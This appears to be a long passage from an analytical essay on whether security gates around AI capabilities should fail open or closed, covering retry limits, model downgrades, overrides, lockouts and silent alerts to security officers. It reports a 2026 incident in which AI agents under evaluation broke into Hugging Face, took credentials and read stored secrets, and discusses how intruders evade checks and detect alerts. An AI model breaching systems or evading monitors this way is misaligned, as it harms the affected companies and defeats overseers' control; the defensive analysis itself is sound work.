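Some failed checks can be retried, and Zabolotnii limits the attempts with a retry budget, βₜ. Each retry, or switch to a different component, reduces the budget by one. At zero, the system can only pass the decision to a person, postpone the action or stop. With a budget of two, the gate could resend a prompt after a connection error and then try a second, equally secure prompt service. Escalation does not turn a failed check into a pass, so if the second service also failed, a security manager would have to resolve the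 problem or take responsibility under a recorded rule.

A colleague's refusal to confirm should not start this sequence, since nothing has broken. The limit on attempts applies to each proposed action separately, so an intruder could get more attempts by changing a word and resubmitting the request. The operator therefore needs a second limit for the whole account.

### Downgrading to a weaker model or standard access

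OpenAI downgrades model access for members of Trusted Access for Cyber whose accounts lack strong enough sign-in protection. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026), OpenAI announced that individual members using its most permissive models would need a new account setting from 1 June, which replaces passwords with passkeys (cryptographic sign-in credentials) or physical security keys. From 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members also needed a passkey stored on a hardware device. Those without one keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access.

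Yubico (2026), which sells such keys, announced that the requirement took effect that day. According to OpenAI's current help page, existing individual members have until 1 October. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the credential must stay on the physical key. Organisations follow a separate procedure, and under the April announcement they could attest that their own sign-in systems resist phishing.

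The downgrade leaves a security researcher with useful tools. In the access levels OpenAI listed in June, the default model was meant for secure code review, patching, threat modelling and general defensive work. Trusted access added malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Exploit development required a further level. A researcher who loses trusted access can still get help writing a patch, but may have trouble proving that the flaw was exploitable or that the patch works.

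A member who lost access because of the account's security settings must correct them, verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI does not promise to approve the application. Support staff cannot override the result. After correcting a technical fault in its own verification process, OpenAI likewise removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply under the current rules. Withdrawing access was the cautious choice if the company could no longer rely on those verifications. But it made people who had done nothing wrong reapply, and a separate, faster queue for them would have done little to weaken security.

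OpenAI has also downgraded individual requests. According to its *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity early in 2026 and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that the system would sometimes catch legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It did not give a percentage or say how many legitimate users were affected. Downgraded accounts could regain the stronger model by joining Trusted Access, and the company planned to judge single requests instead of accounts in most cases.

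Classifiers that flag a small share of all requests can still flag a large share of those from security professionals, whose normal work resembles an attack. In a hypothetical case where classifiers flag 0.5% of all requests and defenders send 1% of all requests, up to half of the defenders' requests could be flagged. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Operators should publish the rate among verified defenders, because the overall rate doesn't show how often the group most likely to be affected is flagged.

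Users also have to know that a downgrade has happened. If a weaker model finds no flaw in a program, a researcher who believes the stronger model checked it may wrongly conclude that the program is safe. When the rerouting began, OpenAI's API request logs included the responding model's name, but only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. The company promised notices in its other products within days.

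The same problem can arise from a missing setting. If a customer approved for OpenAI's highest cyber tier leaves one field out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, they get the model with standard safeguards, and an ordinary reply does not show that the field was missing. Failing towards the restricted version is the right default, but each answer should state which model and access level produced it.

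OpenAI also uses a default of this kind for age. It announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would apply its under-18 settings when the company was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information, and that adults could prove their age to remove the restrictions. This treats "unknown" like "no", as Zabolotnii's rule does, but the user loses only part of the service. Adults whom the system cannot classify are restricted too. If it could confidently classify 95% of adults, a service with ten million adult users would restrict the other 500,000 until they proved their age. Some of them will not want to hand over an identity document or a photograph, so their restrictions may be permanent.

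### Stopping safely in the middle of a task

Refusing a request is usually harmless before a task begins, but refusing the next step halfway through can cause damage. A robot arm that gets no further commands may keep pressing against whatever it is touching, and a delivery robot that halts in a doorway may block people trying to leave.

Chepuri and Srivastava's gate fails closed for ordinary actions. It rejects an action when a signature is invalid, a field is missing, information about the robot's surroundings is out of date or the policy checker crashes. They treat emergencies separately, and let the operator authorise a few actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each one. The robot's controller must not take commands directly from the language model if the gate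 crashes, so they make the gate a required part of the path to the motors.

The conditions are difficult to get right. Releasing force protects a trapped hand but may drop a heavy load. In the paper's tests, an early policy for returning to base left out the condition that the battery be low, so the gate accepted a return it should have refused. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Anyone who can trigger the safe stop can interrupt the robot's work, and the paper notes that repeated false warnings could keep a robot standing still. The researchers have not yet connected the design to a working robot or a full simulator, so their emergency list remains a proposal.

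Software agents can also leave a system in a dangerous intermediate state. Suppose an AI agent is moving a million customer records in batches from an old database table to a new one. For each batch, it copies the records, directs the company's application to the new copies and deletes the old ones. After 600,000 records, the gate can no longer confirm that the agent has permission to continue.

If the gate only refuses the next command, it may interrupt a batch after the data is copied but before the application switches tables. A customer could then change an address in one table while a later step reads the other. The agent may also be holding a database lock that keeps every other user waiting. Each batch should therefore run in a transaction, which the database either applies in full or cancels. If permission is lost during a batch, the database cancels the batch and releases the lock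 without further authorisation.

The company still has 600,000 records in the new table and 400,000 in the old one. It can roll back by moving the 600,000 records to the old table, including any changes customers have made since, or it can complete the migration. Both are large operations that would normally need confirmation. If the gate blocks both, the database stays split and the application may not work properly with either table.

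The colleague should therefore approve a way to back out of the migration when approving the migration. The approval could include a rollback script that engineers have tested and that can change only these records and run only once. The agent must not be able to edit the script. If the failed check suggests that someone has taken over the agent's session, running this script is safer than letting the agent finish.

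Rollback stops being the better choice once the old table can no longer hold the new data, for example because customers have started filling in a field it lacks. An engineer then has to decide how to complete the work. Until that happens, the application can go into read-only mode, so customers can see their records but not change them.

A ten-minute approval will always expire partway through a 40-minute migration. For a long task, the agent should have to start within the ten minutes, and the gate should check its authority again between batches. A suspension then takes effect by the end of the current batch, when every record is in exactly one table.

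### Locking the account

Unlike a refusal, a lockout also blocks later requests. It is most useful against guessing. Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and later versions lock after a limited number of wrong codes. Someone who could enter one six-digit code every second would try all one million codes in less than twelve days. With a limit of ten attempts, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 100,000.

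A lockout lets anyone who can trigger it deny service to the rightful user. A saboteur who reached a weapon's lock could disable the weapon by entering wrong codes. Guards keep most people away from the lock, and a military may prefer a disabled weapon to one in a thief's control. An online account has no such guards, so if five wrong passwords lock it, anyone with the researcher's username can keep the researcher out indefinitely.

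Delays that grow after each failure have a milder form of the same weakness. If the first wait is one second and each later wait is twice as long as the one before, ten failures add up to about 17 minutes of waiting and twenty add up to about twelve days. That defeats a guesser, but if the delay applies to the whole account, the owner has to wait too. The operator should instead apply it to the device or session that produced the failures.

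Nobody can realistically guess the cryptographic secret in a hardware key, so an operator who requires one gains little by locking an account after failed sign-ins. The operator can instead lock the account on stronger evidence of an intruder, such as a reused approval, an altered action or a colleague's report of an unexpected prompt. Even then, suspending the restricted capability and closing the session may be enough. Timeouts should not count towards any limit on failed attempts, because an hour's failure of the prompt service would then lock out every researcher who kept retrying.

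Recovery has to be nearly as strong as the original check, or an intruder will use it as a bypass. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page describes a strict setting that disables recovery by email and text message and prevents support staff from resetting a password or adding a new sign-in method. A user who has lost every key must enter a single-use recovery key saved earlier and then wait 48 hours. A user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

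These rules stop a thief from talking a support worker into handing over an account. A 48-hour delay may also give the owner time to notice that someone else is attempting recovery, but it may be too long for a defender dealing with a break-in in progress. OpenAI requires members to register at least two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a hardware key. A researcher who depends on the restricted model should register two hardware keys and store them in different places, because losing the only qualifying key can end trusted access even if the other method still opens the account.

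### How much a refusal should explain

An honest user who is told "Your approval expired" knows to make a new request, but one who is told only "access denied" has to call the help desk. However, a specific reason also helps an intruder find out which check to attack next. Suppose access requires two separate three-digit codes. If the error message identifies the wrong code, an intruder needs at most 1,000 attempts for each, or 2,000 in total. If it says only that something was wrong, the intruder may need up to a million attempts to find the right combination.

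Chepuri and Srivastava's gate returns a specific code for each rejection, such as one for an expired mission or an object outside its scope, to support recovery and later investigation. In their experiments, they withheld the detailed codes from the model proposing the actions. OpenAI's eligibility page similarly shows members which account requirement they have not met, but support staff will not describe the checks behind a failed identity verification. This division is sensible because repeating the public hardware-key rule gives a thief no new information, while explaining why a forged document failed would help the forger improve it.

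A refusal can leak information even without a message. If the gate stops at the first failed check, a faster refusal indicates an earlier failure. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists response times, output sizes and the mere presence of an interface among the channels through which an attacker-controlled agent could pass information. Its proposed operating system pads outgoing messages and controls their pace. It also gives an agent no interface for a capability that the agent did not declare before starting. An agent that never declared network access has no network function to call, so it receives no refusal from which to learn anything. However, an agent with a new and legitimate need has to go back through the approval process.

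Whether the colleague declined the exploit request or never answered, the researcher's screen could show the same message, "No valid confirmation received", with a reference number. An intruder using the researcher's session would not learn from it that the colleague had become suspicious. The gate would record the exact cause, and the real researcher could find it out by calling the security desk and proving their identity again.

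An AI agent also needs to know whether a refusal is temporary or final. Otherwise it may keep trying variations of a forbidden action, as the airline agent could after a rejection. The gate can give the agent this information without naming the check that failed. After a final refusal, the agent should stop working on that action and report to the person it is working for.

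## When refusing costs more than allowing

A gate that fails closed also blocks legitimate work. If the prompt service goes down for an afternoon, nobody at the software company can get an exploit, including a researcher who needs one to find out whether an emergency patch works. The operator has to weigh the harm from blocking this work against the harm an intruder could do if the gate let unconfirmed requests through.

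### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that a request is illegitimate given that the check failed, L the loss from granting an illegitimate request, and C the cost of refusing an honest one. Letting the request through has an expected loss of qL. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, because only the refusal of an honest request costs anything. Refusing is cheaper when

qL > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C / (C + L).

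Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 in lost work and an exploit in an intruder's hands causes $50 million of damage. Refusing then costs less on average only if more than 1,000 / 50,001,000 of requests, or about one in 50,000, are illegitimate. If the prompt service breaks at random and one request in 100,000 is illegitimate, letting a request through during an outage costs $500 on average and refusing it costs about $1,000, so the gate should fail open. If attackers cause some of the outages, so that one in 10,000 requests during outages is illegitimate, letting a request through costs $5,000 on average and the gate should fail closed.

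It does not take many deliberate outages to move q that far. Let r be the share of all requests that are illegitimate, f the probability that the check fails on an honest request, and g the probability that it fails on an illegitimate one. Bayes' rule gives

q = rg / (rg + (1 − r)f).

If the check fails equally often on intruders' and honest requests (g equals f), a failure is no evidence about the requester, and q equals r. With r at one in 100,000, q crosses the threshold once the check fails about twice as often on an intruder's requests as on honest ones. If it fails ten times as often, q is one in 10,000. If it fails on one honest request in 1,000 and an intruder can make it fail every time, q is about one in 100, roughly 500 times the threshold. A failure is therefore more suspicious in a reliable service than in one that breaks every week.

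The value of q also depends on whether the operator makes the gate fail open or closed. An intruder who breaks the prompt service can only cause a nuisance if the gate fails closed, but gets through if it fails open. An operator who measures q under the closed policy and then switches to the open one will therefore underestimate it.

Nobody knows L precisely for a dangerous capability, and the answer is sensitive to it.

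| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Loss from a wrongful grant | Threshold for q | If q is 1 in 100,000 | If q is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 million | 1 in 50,000 | Fail open | Fail closed |
| $1,000 | $5 million | 1 in 5,000 | Fail open | Fail open |
| $1,000 | $500 million | 1 in 500,000 | Fail closed | Fail closed |
| $100,000 | $50 million | 1 in 500 | Fail open | Fail open |

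The rule also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Refused customers complain to the operator, while most of the damage from a stolen exploit falls on the companies it is used against. If the operator bears only 1% of the $50 million loss, its own threshold is about one in 500, and it will fail open in some cases where refusing would be better overall. Downgrading to a weaker model helps by lowering C. If that model does enough of the work that withholding the exploit costs only $200, the threshold based on the full $50 million drops to one in 250,000, and the gate should withhold the exploit even at the ordinary rate.

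### When attackers cause the outage

Attackers have bypassed a second login factor because it failed open. In March 2022 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned about Russian state-sponsored intruders in the network of a non-governmental organisation. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* explains that the organisation's second-factor product, by default, let logins through on Windows when its server was unreachable. The intruders, who already had administrator rights, cut the connection to that server. This effectively turned off the second factor for the organisation's active accounts, and the intruders went on to reach its cloud storage and email.

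The advisory recommends that organisations review their settings for "fail open" behaviour, then enforce a second factor for every user. CISA adds that any second-factor product can fail open. Failing open is an understandable default, since an administrator who can't log in during an outage can't repair it, but a customer who never looked at the setting had accepted the security risk without knowing it.

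Failing closed would not have removed the intruders, who had administrator rights and might have found another way to disable the check. But under a fail-closed design, cutting the connection would also have locked out the staff, and someone would have asked why.

One incident isn't enough to estimate how often attackers cause outages, so the figure of one in 10,000 is still an assumption. In this case, the intruders made the server unreachable from one organisation's network, while it presumably kept working for everyone else. So if a gate loses contact with a prompt service that other customers can still reach, the operator should treat the failure as a possible attack. A worldwide outage is more likely to be an accident, although an intruder who already holds a stolen session can wait for one.

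### Where refusal is the dangerous choice

Saltzer and Schroeder considered a refusal safe because people notice it quickly and because it gives nothing away. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this depends on the unstated assumption that the system's purpose is to use information. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she has the same information as before and nothing has become worse. But if she asks to change what a machine is doing and the system refuses, the machine keeps doing what it was doing. The software may treat that as a normal state even though, for Alice, the machine is out of control.

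Massacci gives the example of a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the heating controllers lost contact with their server. They were programmed to restart when that happened, and because the flood continued, they restarted repeatedly until the heating shut down. Residents went through a freezing week before somebody disconnected the controllers by hand and reconnected them behind a firewall. Massacci points out that it could have been worse if the software had also refused manual access until it could contact the server.

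He also compares two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a denied request for administrator rights. The pilots tried to pull the nose up, while software acting on faulty sensor data kept pushing it down. The comparison is loose because no component checked the pilots' authority and rejected it, but the crashes do illustrate his point that leaving a system in its present state can be the worst available outcome.

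A data-centre failure in October 2026 fits the argument more closely. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a cable fault cut the only mains feed in use at a British site while a second feed was disconnected for repairs. The power controller still detected voltage on the disconnected line, so it treated the supply as healthy and did not start the generators. For the same reason, it blocked staff when they tried to transfer the load remotely. The batteries, built to last about five minutes, ran out before staff had moved the site to a standby supply, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours. Google has since made the controller check the position of the circuit breakers as well as the voltage. It also wrote manual procedures for restarting the generators and has staff practise them twice per shift.

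Massacci criticises the standards for not explaining how to choose between failing open and failing closed. In a catalogue of control-system security, the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, but doesn't tell them how. Massacci does not conclude that physical systems should fail open. He imagines an experienced pilot on the ground who could take over an aircraft in trouble by satellite, and notes that nobody would want a terrorist to have the same power.

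The decision rule partly answers this, provided C includes what the machine does after the refusal. For an AI agent that runs a factory's cooling system, refusing a command to increase the cooling may cost far more than $1,000 if the equipment is already overheating. A request to switch off the same system's temperature alarm can wait. Operators should therefore set the failure mode for each command, using a safe stop where one exists. A request for an exploit is close to the case Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, because a refusal leaves the requester no worse off. The exception is a defender in the middle of an attack, whose situation gets worse while they wait.

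### Outages that led companies to promise to fail open

Two large internet companies had worldwide outages in 2025 because a check broke and the software stopped serving requests. One was Google, which runs every request to its cloud services through Service Control, software that confirms that the request is authorised and the customer is within their usage quota. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check without proper error handling. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. The policy spread to every region within seconds and made Service Control repeatedly crash and restart. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, whose checkout pages failed that day, reproduces Google's full incident report.

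Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions because restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once. Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that if one check fails the software "can still serve API requests." It also promised to improve its testing so that software handles errors correctly and fails open "if need be."

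Anyone who wants to copy that commitment needs to read it carefully. The fault was in a quota check, and a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does little harm. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and it is unclear from the published wording whether those checks would fail open too. If they did, an outage could let anyone act on a customer's account.

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and one of its products scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a database change made the scoring model's configuration file grow past a size limit, and the software that reads it crashed (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to many websites got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later, after engineers replaced the file with an earlier version they knew to be good.

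Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its software at the time. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had no rules based on the score noticed nothing, but those who used it to block suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people. Whether carrying on after an error amounts to failing open therefore depends on what value the software fills in for the missing answer and what the next component does with that value.

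The outage also hit Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they reach a company's internal applications. Most users who tried to log in during the first part of the outage got an error page, and Cloudflare states that none of them reached the application behind it. People who had already logged in could carry on. Access therefore failed closed, but it shut out legitimate employees for more than an hour and a half. Even after engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of another hour.

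In its November post-mortem, Cloudflare promised to review how its software behaves after errors but did not commit to failing open. It made that commitment after another outage on 5 December, which according to Cloudflare (2025) affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in the critical components that carry traffic. If a configuration file was corrupt or out of range, the software would return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

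By the time Cloudflare completed the work in 2026, its policy had become more selective. It now uses the last known good configuration when possible, which it calls "fail stale." Otherwise, its teams have chosen "fail open" or "fail close" for each case, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. This is better than a general promise to fail open because engineers have to consider what each check protects. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on the second outage, describes the choice between open and closed as one of many trade-offs between security and reliability that engineers make, often without noticing.

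### How a dangerous capability differs from a bot score

The decision rule explains why Cloudflare can reasonably pass unscored traffic. Suppose turning away a real visitor costs a shop ten cents and admitting a bot costs it one cent. The threshold is then 0.10 / 0.11, so the shop should let requests through unless more than about 91% come from bots. The threshold for the exploit request was one in 50,000.

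| Check | If the system fails open | If it fails closed | Can the operator undo a wrongful grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage quota | Some customers use more than they should | Every customer's service stops | Mostly, by billing or limiting them later |
| Bot score | Websites receive unwanted automated traffic | Real visitors cannot reach the sites | Partly, by blocking the bots once scoring returns |
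| Employee login | Anyone may reach internal applications | Employees cannot start work | No, if someone has copied data |
| Second confirmation of an exploit request | An intruder may get a working exploit | A researcher waits or uses a weaker model | No |

The number of people a failed check would block also matters. Refusing everyone when a bot score fails blocks millions of visitors who did not cause the fault, while refusing when a second confirmation for exploits fails delays a few researchers who know whom to call. Most websites also have other defences behind the bot score, such as their own logins, but if the confirmation is the last control before the exploit, no later check will catch a request allowed by mistake.

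The failure of Google's safety filter for its Gemini models in February 2026 had a different result from the quota check failure. A faulty configuration change caused the filter to lose capacity, and for nearly two hours customers who used the models through Google Cloud got more errors than usual. Google Cloud does not describe this as failing closed or say whether any requests went through unfiltered, but the errors suggest that the service generally did not answer when it could not filter. Google promised stricter validation of changes and better alerts, but did not promise in its incident report to fail open.

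Some parts of a gate can usefully fall back on the last known good state. If the current policy file is corrupt, yesterday's version will usually give the right answer. It will lack any restriction added since then, so the gate should accept an old policy only up to a fixed age, and should keep the list of suspended accounts separately and update it more often. A second confirmation has no such fallback, because a bound approval is valid only once.

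### Certificate revocation on the web

For years, web browsers failed open on a security check. A browser trusts that it has reached a bank's real website because a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, has signed a certificate for the site's cryptographic key. If a thief steals the key, the authority revokes the certificate. Browsers used to check for revocation while connecting, by querying the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If the server didn't answer, most browsers connected anyway, which engineers call a soft fail.

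Browser makers had good reasons to load a site when its certificate revocation check got no answer. If browsers had refused, a fault at one large certificate authority would have made many websites unreachable. Hotel and airport networks often block the internet until the visitor has used a login page, so a browser that insisted on an answer could not have opened a secure login page. Even if only one check in 100 failed, someone who opened 50 secure sites a day would lose access to one about every two days. The checks also revealed to the authority which sites people visited, and they were slow. In 2012, Google's engineers put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second.

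A thief with a stolen key usually has to intercept the victim's connection to use it, and from that position the thief can also block the query to the authority. The check therefore worked only when nobody was attacking. In the decision rule, g was close to one. In 2012, Google dropped the online check for most certificates in Chrome and began sending browsers a selected list of revoked certificates instead.

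The industry has since moved away from the live check without making it fail closed. In 2025 Mozilla gave desktop Firefox users a compressed record of revoked certificates, which the browser can search without contacting the certificate authority. Let's Encrypt, the largest such authority, shut down its OCSP servers that August. Certificates also expire sooner. Industry rules limit those issued since March 2026 to 200 days, down from 398, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt offers some that last about six days.

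A stored revocation list still fails open for any certificate revoked since the last update. Expiry fails closed, because a browser with a correct clock can recognise an expired certificate without contacting a server. The operator of an AI system can use both stored lists and expiry for standing access. If each researcher's authorisation lasts 24 hours and renews automatically, a two-hour fault in the renewal service stops only those whose authorisation runs out during the fault. Under the same rule, a suspended researcher loses access within a day even if the suspension notice never reaches the gate. Neither method can replace the second confirmation, because it concerns an action that nobody has considered before.

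### Emergency override

The usual compromise is to fail closed and give a few people an emergency override. This works because a few very expensive cases often account for much of the average cost of refusal. Suppose that out of 100 honest requests refused during outages, 99 cost $100 each and one, from a defender dealing with a break-in, costs $90,100. The average is the $1,000 used earlier, which meant the gate should fail open for everyone at the ordinary rate of illegitimate requests. If the defender can use an override, the other refusals cost only $100 each. The threshold for failing closed on those requests falls to about one illegitimate request in 500,000, so the gate should fail closed for them even at the ordinary rate.

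For the urgent request itself, the threshold is about one in 560, which is much easier to meet. However, an intruder who learns that urgent requests get through will claim that theirs is urgent. The override helps only if the operator can keep the rate of illegitimate uses below that threshold.

Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that medical care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules and that in a crisis, access to information comes before privacy. A doctor who can't see an unconscious patient's allergies may give a drug that kills the patient. Hospitals therefore let clinicians open records outside their normal permissions, usually after they give a reason.

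Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. In one month, about 43% of the 12,258 users invoked the exception a total of more than 295,000 times, or about 56 times each on average. They used it to open the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was also too large, and the recorded reasons too vague, for anyone to audit it properly.

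Most of the clinicians in these figures were probably treating the patients whose records they opened, under rules that did not match the way hospitals work. A nurse who covers another ward for a night needs those patients' records, and if the rules tie access to the nurse's usual ward, the override is the only way to do the job. Røstad's thesis therefore recommends fitting access control to the process of care. When overrides are routine, it is also hard to detect an employee who looks up a neighbour's record out of curiosity, because there are hundreds of thousands of legitimate uses.

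Keeping an override exceptional requires reviewing its use. The workload is the number of people who hold the override, multiplied by how often each one uses it and how long each review takes. At two minutes each, reviewing 295,000 uses takes about 9,800 hours, which is a month's full-time work for about 65 people. If six people at the software company can override the confirmation for exploits and each does so once every three months, the company has only two uses a month to review, so a reviewer can spend an hour on each and telephone the people involved.

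The small number of holders also keeps q low. The company can check six people thoroughly, give them separate hardware keys and train them to recognise a caller who invents an emergency. The holders should work different shifts, because staff will share credentials if nobody can invoke the override at night. No single holder should be able to add another.

An override should also expire quickly, for example after 30 minutes, and cover only one user and one task. This limits L, because an intruder who steals an override gets brief rather than permanent access. If the emergency lasts longer, the holder can invoke the override again, which creates another record and gives someone else another chance to question its use. An override with no end date tends to remain available after the emergency and become a routine way to skip the check.

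As soon as someone invokes the override, the gate itself should alert security officers who are not holders, and the person who invokes it should have no way to prevent this. An alert during the 30 minutes may let an officer stop a misuse that a review the next day could only discover. If the gate can't send the alert, the right response depends on how much harm a delay could do. A hospital should open the record and send the alert later, because the patient may die in the meantime. A gate in front of an exploit-writing model should normally refuse, because an override without the alert is a way to fail open.

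Someone other than the holder should then review every use of the override, ideally by the next working day. Reviewing a sample is not enough when there are only two uses a month and one bad one could cost $50 million. Judging by the Norwegian logs, free-text reasons seem to help little, so the holder should have to give the number of an open incident, which the reviewer can check against the incident record. Several justified uses for the same reason are evidence that the normal rule is wrong. If researchers keep using the override because their colleagues are asleep in another time zone, the company needs more approvers, and overrides should become less frequent once it has them.

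The override must also work when the normal systems are down. During Cloudflare's November outage, most customers could not log in to the dashboard because login relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare later included better break-glass access in its recovery plan. Google took about an hour to post its first notice of the June outage because the outage had also taken down the system for posting them. An override for the exploit gate should therefore not use the same sign-in service, prompt service or network as the confirmation it replaces, and the company should test it with all three switched off.

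Some capabilities, such as copying a model's weights, should have no override and stay locked until the normal confirmation works again. A company may urgently need a model to analyse an attack, but it is hard to think of an emergency in which someone must copy the weights and can't wait for a second person to confirm. Refusing would delay a legitimate copy by a few hours, whereas a theft of the weights can't be undone.

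## Silent alerts to named security officers

A refusal stops one request, but the requester can try again. A thief using a researcher's session can wait for a colleague who approves more readily, ask for something less conspicuous, or look for a route that doesn't require confirmation. Someone at the company has to find out in time to act, and the failed confirmation may be the earliest evidence of the theft.

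### One alert from trigger to decision

Suppose the colleague in the hypothetical case knows that the researcher is on holiday and presses "I did not expect this" in the fourth minute. The gate refuses the request and shows the thief "No valid confirmation received" with a reference number. It also pages the security officer on duty without revealing this to the thief.

Most failed confirmations don't justify paging anyone. The decision rule for refusals can be adapted to alerts. Let q again be the probability that the request is illegitimate, A the cost of having an officer look into it, and S the loss that a prompt look prevents if the requester is an intruder. An alert is worth sending when

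qS > A, or equivalently q > A / S.

Suppose it costs $100 for the officer to look at an alert. The gate has already withheld the exploit, so S is less than $50 million. If an unwatched intruder would get an exploit some other way one time in ten, and the officer would always prevent it, S is $5 million and the threshold is one in 50,000. A single timeout on an ordinary day has a one in 100,000 chance of coming from an intruder, which is below the threshold. A replayed approval is far above it, even if software faults cause 99 out of 100 replays. The rule treats each alert separately, so it ignores that officers give each alert less attention when there are many.

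| Event at the gate | Alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague reports an unexpected prompt | Page the officer now | A person who knows the researcher finds the request suspicious |
| Someone presents a used approval, or an approval for a different action | Page the officer now | Working software rarely produces either |
| Someone invokes the emergency override | Page the officer now | The normal confirmation did not take place |
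| The gate loses contact with a prompt service that other customers can reach | Page the officer now | An intruder may have cut the connection |
| One account has several timeouts in a day | Review the same day | An intruder may be looking for a willing approver |
| The colleague declines and gives a reason | Record only | Colleagues often disagree about work |
| One request times out | Record only | People are often away from their phones |

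If a colleague ignores a strange prompt, it times out, and nobody investigates timeouts under these rules. The company therefore has to teach approvers that ignoring a prompt does not report it.

The alert should contain what the officer needs to make a first decision: the account, the device and its network address, the action in the words the colleague saw, and the exact cause of the failure, which the gate does not show the requester. It should also list whatever else the session is running, any earlier alerts about the same account or system, and the phone numbers on file for the researcher and the colleague. It should not include passwords or any part of an exploit, because an alert may pass through systems with weaker protection than the gate.

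The alert also has to travel by a route that the intruder can't read or block. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents took credentials that included some for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they could have seen alerts posted there. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included sensor credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An officer's pager should therefore not depend on the company's chat, email or sign-in service, and the gate should be able to send alerts but not withdraw them.

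The officer has five minutes to acknowledge the page. Otherwise, the system calls a deputy, then the head of security five minutes later. If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, the gate suspends the account's access to the restricted model. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the alert, so whoever answers gets a separate deadline for deciding what to do. In this case, the officer calls the researcher, who is away and has not signed in for a week, and then ends the session.

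OpenAI adopted deadlines of this kind after the incident, for monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Both measures extend fail-closed design to the human response, since the default is to stop when staff are unsure or do not respond.

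If each step takes as long as its target allows, an hour passes between detection and pause. The agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several, so an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt them. It would be too slow for a request that produces a working exploit in two minutes, so the gate has to refuse it before the officer decides anything.

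The officer must be able to stop the session without asking a manager, since a deadline is of little use if the officer then has to find someone with authority to act. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of controls for federal computer systems, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control SI-4(7), an organisation chooses in advance the least disruptive actions that would end a suspicious event. For the exploit gate, the officer could first close the session, then suspend the account, and switch off the capability for everyone only as a last resort. Restoring access should require a second person, because a mistaken restart may put an exploit in an intruder's hands, which is worse than losing a few hours of work to a mistaken stop.

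Closing one session achieves little when hundreds of agents share what they learn, so security officers with the power to stop a system also need software that can find everything that needs stopping. OpenAI ended the evaluation involved in the breach on 20 July. It had shut down all known workloads of the research model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Part of that delay may reflect decisions to widen the shutdown, but the company is now building tools that halt evaluations across the organisation by type of workload, agent or task.

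### What silence gains and what it costs

*Panic Passwords*, a 2008 paper by Clark and Hengartner on duress passwords, separates a system's observable response, which the person at the keyboard can see, from its unobserved reaction, which that person can't. In these terms, an alert is silent only if the observable response is the same whether or not the system sends one. If a refusal normally takes one second but takes three when the gate also pages an officer, an intruder can detect the alert by timing the refusal. The gate should therefore send the refusal without waiting for the pager.

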